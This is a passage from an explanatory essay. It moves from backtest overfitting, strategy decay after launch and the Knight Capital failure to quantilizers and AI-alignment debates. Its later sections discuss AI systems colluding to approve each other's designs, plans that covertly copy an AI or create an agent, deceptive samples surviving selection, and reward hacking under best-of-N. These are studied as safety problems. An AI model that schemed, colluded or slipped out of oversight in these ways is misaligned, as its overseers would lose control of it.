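3. Rank that candidate against all the others on the remaining eight slices.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight slices.

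The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median on the other slices. For the monthly rules on random prices, it was 55%, so choosing the winner was no better than choosing at random. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect by raising returns at the start of each month, and the probability fell to 13%. They suggest rejecting rules when the probability is above 5%, which would have excluded even the rule that exploited the real effect.

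The method works only if the researcher includes every candidate. It can't detect wrong assumptions about trading costs or a change in the market after the data ends. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the method to search for strategies, because the winners would then be overfitted to it too.

### What happened after launch

Banks and fund companies use backtests to sell strategies, so researchers can compare the advertised results with later ones. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) summarizes a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 bank strategies, which had an average of 10.7 years of backtested results and 4.6 years of live results. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 72% from backtest to live trading. Only 18 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had negative ratios. Sharpe ratios fell by 30 percentage points more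 for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which would be expected if complexity gives designers more settings to adjust.

These figures may look too good if failed products disappear from the data. According to the Risk.net article *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, Sharpe ratios fell after launch by 90% for strategies that banks had retired and by 73% for those still running.

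*The Smart Beta Mirage* (Huang, Song and Xiang, 2024) studied 238 US exchange-traded funds that follow rule-based stock indexes. Before the funds launched, the indexes' alpha, or return above what their exposure to the overall market would predict, averaged 2.77% a year. After launch, it averaged −0.44%. The decline was larger when the fund company had more control over the index's design, and smaller when several funds tracked the same index.

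Fund companies also have a reason to keep searching for impressive backtests, because investors respond to them. Huang and colleagues found that when an index's returns before launch were one standard deviation higher, monthly flows into the fund were six percentage points higher during its first year.

The largest comparison, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), covers 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu scaled every strategy to 10% annual volatility and compared returns in the six and twelve months before and after launch. Annual returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points after launch, equivalent to a drop of 0.2 to 0.3 in the Sharpe ratio. These figures leave out trading costs, so investors probably did worse. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

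Liu and Huang and colleagues disagree about the cause of the decline. Liu attributes most of it to timing: institutions launch a type of strategy after it has had a good run, and the run then ends. The decline was more than four percentage points larger for strategies launched in the most favourable fifth of conditions than in the least favourable fifth. Huang and colleagues tested for a timing effect by comparing each index with the oldest one of its type or with a standard academic measure. The decline remained about as large, and they conclude that the designers had searched the data too extensively.

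The choice of comparison may explain part of this disagreement. Liu compares each strategy with the average of all the others of its type. If designers overfitted all of them to a similar degree, subtracting the average would hide the overfitting. However, Liu found a similar result using an outside benchmark from Bloomberg. The two studies also cover different products, so both explanations could be right. Either way, investors could learn little from a strategy's backtest about whether it would beat similar ones.

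### Strategies written by language models

Language models make it easy to generate candidate strategies, and each program they write counts as another trial. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) scores strategies from language models by backtesting them on seven assets, including cryptocurrency and US shares, and averages several independent runs. Repeated runs show how much a model's output varies, but not how the strategies would do on other prices, since every run uses the same price history.

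*MintEval* (2026) tests whether a model's code implements the trading strategy that the user described. This is useful because a backtest of the wrong program doesn't measure how the intended strategy performs. But most of the benchmark's reference strategies lose money after costs, so a model can pass by correctly implementing a losing strategy.

Language models also create a new kind of leak. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which companies did well in 2023, so when it picks stocks in a backtest of 2023, it may use information that no trader had at the time. A strategy written as fixed code can have the same leak if the model's training data influenced its rules. The test period therefore has to come after the model's training data ends, which leaves little data for testing a new model. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a 2026 benchmark designed to prevent this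 leak, reports that the agents earned the return from exposure to the overall market (beta), which a cheap index fund also provides, and no return beyond that (alpha).

### Prices that react

A strategy that exploited a real pattern in past prices may still fail once a firm uses it. In a backtest, the strategy can buy any amount at the recorded price. Suppose it earns 0.1% per trade in the simulation. If the firm's real orders push the price up by 0.15% before they are complete, the strategy loses money on every trade. The backtest leaves out how other people respond to the orders, just as the machine-written simulators for games leave out a rule.

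Other traders can also learn what the strategy does. Large fund managers rebalance their portfolios and replace expiring commodity contracts on regular schedules, and Bailey and colleagues note that hedge funds often try to profit from these predictable trades. Such a hedge fund is looking for a best response to a fixed strategy, like a trained attacker in Go. Other firms may instead find the same pattern and compete for the same profit until little remains.

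It is hard to measure how much of the decline after launch comes from such reactions. Liu cites Falck and colleagues, who found that returns on published trading strategies fell by about 43% after publication, but that overfitting explained most of the drop. For the exchange-traded funds, Huang and colleagues found that the decline was no larger in bigger funds or in those holding stocks that are harder to trade, although crowding would predict that it would be. They also found a decline when they counted only the years after academics had published the underlying idea. In Liu's data, launching many similar strategies at once did not increase the average decline, although it made backtests less informative about the first six months.

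*Trading with the Devil* (2025) looked for this kind of decay in a strategy based on TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google. The strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily, with no sudden drop when Google released either version of the model. The paper attributes the decline to growing use of such models, but a market that gradually became less like the model's training data could also explain it. The test was a backtest, so it could not include any reaction to the strategy's own trades.

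The evidence therefore supports luck in selection more strongly than adaptation as an explanation for these products. This may not hold for faster or more specialized strategies, where one firm's orders make up more of the trading and rivals have more to gain from predicting them. Firms keep such strategies secret, so there is little public data on them.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its servers was running the wrong code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order.

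Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The software reused a flag that had activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards.

In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new software to seven of eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then began doing the same.

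Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight ended up with unintended positions worth more than $6 billion and later paid a $12 million penalty.

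No backtest of the new software could have prevented this, because the old software made the trades. A check that all eight servers had the same code would have caught the mistake. A position limit that automatically stopped trading would also have caught it, even if nobody had understood the cause.

### Rules on testing and stopping algorithms

European Union rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment and to have controls in place during trading. The main details are in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working under stress. The regulation does not require evidence that the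 strategy is profitable.

A firm that has passed these tests must still limit the algorithm when it first goes live, for example by capping the number and value of its orders and the size of its positions. Automatic checks must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, and must review its systems every year.

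The US market access rule, which the Commission found Knight had violated, focuses more on live controls. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes.

Both sets of rules assume that some faults will get through testing. Live limits don't depend on anyone having predicted the fault, so they can contain losses from an overfitted strategy, an opponent who has learned to exploit the strategy, or a bad installation. They work best against sudden failures, because a strategy that loses a little every day may stay within its limits for months. The firm then has to notice that the live results no longer match the backtest.

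Stopping an algorithm is also less safe than stopping an email agent. A kill function cancels orders that have not gone through, but the firm still owns everything the algorithm has bought. Knight had to sell its unwanted shares at a loss after the faulty trading ended. Even after approving a strategy, a trading firm therefore needs limits tight enough to stop the algorithm before its positions become dangerous, and people who can take over when it stops.

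## Sampling whole policies from a trusted distribution

Choosing the best of many backtests favours strategies that got lucky, and can also favour strategies that do harm the test doesn't measure. An AI that only tries to make money on the stock market, for example, has no reason to avoid causing a crash. This example comes from *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

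Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the strategies human traders would write. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the top scorer. This limits harm even if nobody can detect it. The limit is useful when selection is mild, but very weak when only a few trusted strategies can beat the opponent.

### The bound on unseen cost

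Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and q the top fraction the quantilizer picks from. Each option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, an option that straddles the cutoff has its probability multiplied by a smaller factor, and the rest get a probability of zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option.

Now let c(a) be the cost of option a that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

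$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}E_D[c]$$

Picking from the top tenth therefore raises the expected unseen cost at most tenfold.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 trusted trading strategies, and one of them has a hidden flaw that would cost $1 million. Picking a strategy at random has an expected cost of $1,000. If the flawed strategy is among the 100 best scorers, picking at random from those raises the expected cost to $10,000. If the flaw gives it the highest score, a firm that always picks the top scorer loses the full $1 million.

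Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a method picks some option 20 times as often as the trusted distribution does, and all the hidden cost lies in that option, the expected cost rises twentyfold. Among methods that never pick an option more than ten times as often as the trusted distribution does, picking from the top tenth gives the highest average score.

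Ordinary generate-and-filter has a similar bound if its candidates are independent draws from the trusted distribution. The chance that option a appears among N candidates is at most N times D(a), so taking the best of N raises the expected hidden cost by a factor of at most N.

Larger batches cause problems in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as a robot model chose from more candidates, it increasingly picked ones whose predicted scores were too high. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates, spreading the choice over several high scorers raised that share by 8 or 9 percentage points, but spreading it too widely lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers from language models, because the program that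 scores them may be reliable only for typical answers.

### Hidden benefits and a test on three games

The bound holds only if hidden effects are never good. Suppose trusted strategies have an average hidden loss of $1,000, but some have hidden benefits of up to $1,000. Those benefits could offset larger losses among the top scorers when the average is taken. By Carey's extension of the theorem, picking from the top tenth could then lose up to $19,000 on average instead of $10,000. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

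In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous task could have very large hidden effects in both directions. In that case, copying the trusted distribution is the only approach that has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of 3,835 recorded human attempts did substantially better than a program that copied all of them.

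In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain copying, although they beat the score-maximizing agent in all three. The guarantee applied only in one of these two, a pinball game. It limits hidden harm but does not ensure better results than copying, and Carey's trained networks only approximated true quantilizers.

### One choice or twenty

In a task with many moves, a program can quantilize in two ways. It can pick from the top tenth of actions at every step, or it can pick one policy from the top tenth of whole policies and then follow it.

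If the program picks at every step, each action can be up to ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, given what came before. These factors multiply. For a sequence of 20 actions,

$$Q(a_1,\ldots,a_{20})\le\frac{D(a_1,\ldots,a_{20})}{q^{20}}$$

With q = 0.1, the bound on expected cost is a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. Suppose a series of 20 orders would crash a market, and a trusted trader who has placed the earlier orders in the series has a one-in-ten chance of placing the next. The trader completes the series with probability 10<sup>−20</sup>. If each of these orders scores highest at its step, it fills the top tenth by itself, so the program places all 20 every time.

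If the program instead picks once among whole policies, no policy becomes more than ten times as likely. Any resulting sequence of events is then also at most ten times as likely, however many steps it has, so the chance of the crash is at most 10<sup>−19</sup>.

This assumes that the opponent responds to each policy as before. A rival who learns that the firm now uses only top-scoring policies may change tactics. The firm then has to measure the average cost of the trusted policies under the rival's new behaviour.

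Drawing whole policies independently also matters. Systems such as FAMOU instead improve a program through repeated revisions. If a system keeps the best of ten revisions in each of 20 rounds, it examines only 200 candidates, but the bound relative to unselected revisions is again 10<sup>20</sup>. Repeated selection finds good programs quickly because it can reach ones the original generator would almost never write. For the same reason, trusting the generator gives little assurance about them.

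Selecting once among whole policies gains much less than selecting separately at each step. If the scores at each step are independent and normally distributed, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top tenth at each of 20 steps gains a total of 35 single-step standard deviations. Choosing once from the top tenth of whole policies gains 7.8, or 22% as much, because good and bad steps partly cancel within each policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

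### Kosoy's version for sequential tasks

The factor of 10<sup>20</sup> is a worst case in which harm depends on the whole sequence. If the steps are independent and each does separate harm, choosing from the top tenth every time raises the expected harm at each step, and therefore the total, at most tenfold.

Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for tasks between these extremes. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy assumes that the unseen penalty is attached to individual states, and that a trusted reference policy would incur an average penalty of at most 1.

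The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state that the new policy visits most heavily compared with the reference policy. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the new policy spends 8%, a penalty that costs the reference policy an average of 1 costs the new one 8. Kosoy's method therefore looks for the policy π with the highest value of

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)-\eta\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

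where R(s) is the known reward in state s, Z<sub>π</sub>(s) and Z<sub>σ</sub>(s) are the shares of time that the new policy and the reference policy spend there, and η sets how heavily to count the unseen cost. (Later steps count for less in these shares.) The ratio is infinite if the new policy enters a state the reference policy never reaches, so the method rules out such policies.

Like the sequence form in limit poker, this method works with how often play reaches each point instead of listing every policy. Linear programming finds the best guaranteed value in polynomial time. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that the policy itself can also be found in polynomial time. The policy may have to randomize, but if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, it needs to depend only on the current state.

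The argument depends mostly on the assumption about costs. A penalty on states can represent the harm of holding a dangerously large position, but not a harm that comes from 20 orders in a certain sequence, unless the state records the earlier orders. Recording the full history would make the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the ratios could again become enormous.

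Kosoy's method also requires the designer to know the probabilities of moving between states. In an adversarial task, those probabilities depend partly on the opponent's behaviour, so the method works against a known, fixed opponent but does not cover one who adapts. Kosoy left tasks with unknown probabilities, hidden information or continuous states for later work.

### The price of beating a strong opponent

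Suppose one trusted policy in a million beats the opponent. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth then wins at most once in 100,000 attempts. To win every time, it has to pick from the top millionth, which can make a policy a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Winning half the time still requires a factor of 500,000.

No selection method avoids this. Any method that always wins must make some winning policies at least a million times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution, and those could be the policies with the hidden cost. If the trusted policies have an average hidden cost of $1, the bound on the selected policy's expected hidden cost is $1 million. If the opponent improves until only one policy in a billion wins, the bound rises to $1 billion.

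The compute required rises at the same rate. Finding a one-in-a-million policy takes a million samples on average, and about three million for a 95% chance of success. Jermyn (2022) points out in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so a larger or better-trained model may reach the same performance with less compute.

For Jermyn, the natural source of a trusted distribution is a language model trained on human writing and asked how a good person would do the task. Asking for an extremely capable person makes good strategies more common, but it also makes the model more likely to imitate people who could do serious damage. In rare samples, the model may even imitate a deceptive AI posing as a helpful expert.

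Selection can make such rare samples common among the winners. Suppose one policy in ten million comes from a deceptive imitation and beats every opponent in the test. If one in a million of all sampled policies wins, 10% of the winners are deceptive. If a better opponent then defeats nine tenths of the honest winners but none of the deceptive ones, just over half the remaining winners are deceptive.

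One reader replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without human examples, not to make a generative model safer. The reader limited this claim to cases where the model is already safe and light filtering is enough. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't cover tasks where the opponent beats almost every strategy people would write.

### Whether people can check a powerful plan

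When the bound is weak, designers have to rely more on examining the strategy itself. In a 2022 list of difficulties in AI alignment that MIRI publishes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot do this for the outputs that matter most.

Yudkowsky is concerned with AIs more capable than people, and especially with "pivotal" acts, which would be powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Such an act would depend on facts the AI had worked out and people didn't know, so people could not predict all its results. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physics they don't know.

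One reply is that a check doesn't always require understanding. Nobody can follow the reasons for all of Cepheus's moves, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit on what any opponent can win. The security rules for email agents also hold no matter what an attacker writes.

These checks work because the rules of poker are complete and the email agent can act only through known tools. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe. His argument is about plans that work through the real world, where no simulator contains all the relevant rules. Even for a small chess variant, a simulator could pass its test while missing an important rule.

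People usually manage with imperfect checks because they can learn from a failure and try again. Yudkowsky answers that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI might kill everyone. This makes the argument strong for plans with irreversible effects that depend on unknown facts about physics or human minds, but much weaker for a strategy confined to a game or a well-defined interface. It leaves open how much useful work falls between these cases.

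Drexler's open agency is a partial reply. It separates the generation, evaluation and execution of plans, so no model both invents a plan and has the power to carry it out, and people can reject any plan they don't understand well enough. Rejecting such plans may mean giving up the most powerful ones, and Yudkowsky thinks that would leave the world exposed to whoever builds a dangerous AI next.

Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to collude. In one example, an AI that designs tiny machines could promise half the universe to any AI that approves its design. The scheme works only if the approving AI can verify the promise, which Yudkowsky says is beyond human-level intelligences. A simple program, such as a best-response calculation, can't make such a deal. Designers should therefore use such programs as checkers wherever the property they care about is precise enough for a program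 to test.

### Whether tools turn into agents

Branwen objects that people who separate planning from action will lose to people who don't. One reason is the delay caused by human overseers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that agents are more flexible. An agent can do everything a tool can by limiting itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as the tool, and better whenever actions help.

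Branwen adds that choosing actions also makes a system better at learning. An experiment that can stop once the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the data a fixed-length one needs. An AI that chooses its own data, experiments and computing time has similar advantages.

Flexibility is a weaker reason to prefer agents over complete strategies than over tools that answer one question at a time. A complete strategy can react to events, and can learn from them if its designers fix the learning method in advance. In a game with known rules, any program an agent could run is a complete strategy, so an agent has no advantage in principle. Designers can also let an agent explore freely in a simulator and deploy only the strategy it learned.

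Computing during play still helps when designers can't store every answer or anticipate every situation. For example, search improved the Barrage program's results, although the Generals.io network reached the top of its ladder without search. The pressure Branwen describes exists, but it is much stronger in some tasks than in others.

Karnofsky responds to worries about agents by arguing that almost all software can run as a tool, and that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone. Branwen objects that a capable planner may contain its own search, which could turn up plans that work better by using deception or extra resources. A summary written for users may also leave out an important drawback of the plan.

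Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that separating planning from action may fail for another reason. A good plan makes the best use of available resources, and one of the most useful is the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without saying so, for example by copying the AI's software into another system as a side effect, or by arranging for people to keep asking the AI for advice and following it.

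A reader objected that a bounded instruction would prevent this, because if someone asks the AI for a million paperclips and tells it to stop there, an agent that kept making them would be disobeying. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop applies only to the suggesting, and does not prevent the plan from creating an agent. Armstrong also acknowledged that showing how far this simple example applies to real systems would take much more work.

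*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this risk with a fictional story in which a user asks a language model without goals of its own for a better way to get many paperclips by the next day. The model suggests a short program that asks the model for ideas, has it write code for each idea, and runs all of the code. The user reads the program, sees that it could do almost anything, and doesn't run it. The essay concedes that this counts in favour of such models, since an agent with a goal might have tried to get the program past the user.

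Reading the program worked here because it was short and its purpose was obvious. MIRI's summary offers a different defence, that a quantilizer will rarely hand its task to a maximizing agent if few plans in the trusted distribution do so. If one trusted plan in 10,000 does, sampling from the top hundredth of plans raises the chance to at most 1%. This defence is weaker now that people routinely give work to AI agents, because a distribution based on current human behaviour will contain many such plans.

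### Whether a winning strategy has to search

A vetted strategy can win without a goal-directed search. The poker program Cepheus only looks up probabilities in a table, and in principle a table could replace the search in any finite game. A neural network without a separate search program may still have learned something like planning during training, and good results alone can't rule this out.

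Search has a much greater advantage in large tasks, because a program that calculates answers as needed can be far smaller and stronger than a table of them. The lookahead in evolved capture-the-flag programs shows that selection for results can favour search even when no one asks for it. Armstrong's argument is therefore more plausible for open-ended tasks than for small games.

Whether the search is dangerous depends on what it can affect and what its goal is. DeepStack searches for good bets, but it outputs only poker actions, works from the rules of poker, and starts afresh with each hand. In contrast, a negotiating program that searches for messages likely to change a person's mind can affect people in ways its designers don't understand, even if its only goal is to sell a van. This is the situation Yudkowsky worries about.

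The quantilizer's bound applies equally to tables and to policies that search, as long as they come from the trusted distribution and the average hidden cost includes the harm that searching policies might do. The bound offers little or no protection for a strategy obtained by heavy optimization, so designers have to limit the search directly. They can restrict the program's actions, computing time and memory, and stop it from changing its own code. In a game, the rules already impose some of these limits. In a negotiation, designers could require the program to choose from a list of approved offers instead of writing its own messages, though it would then miss some deals that a freer program would have made.
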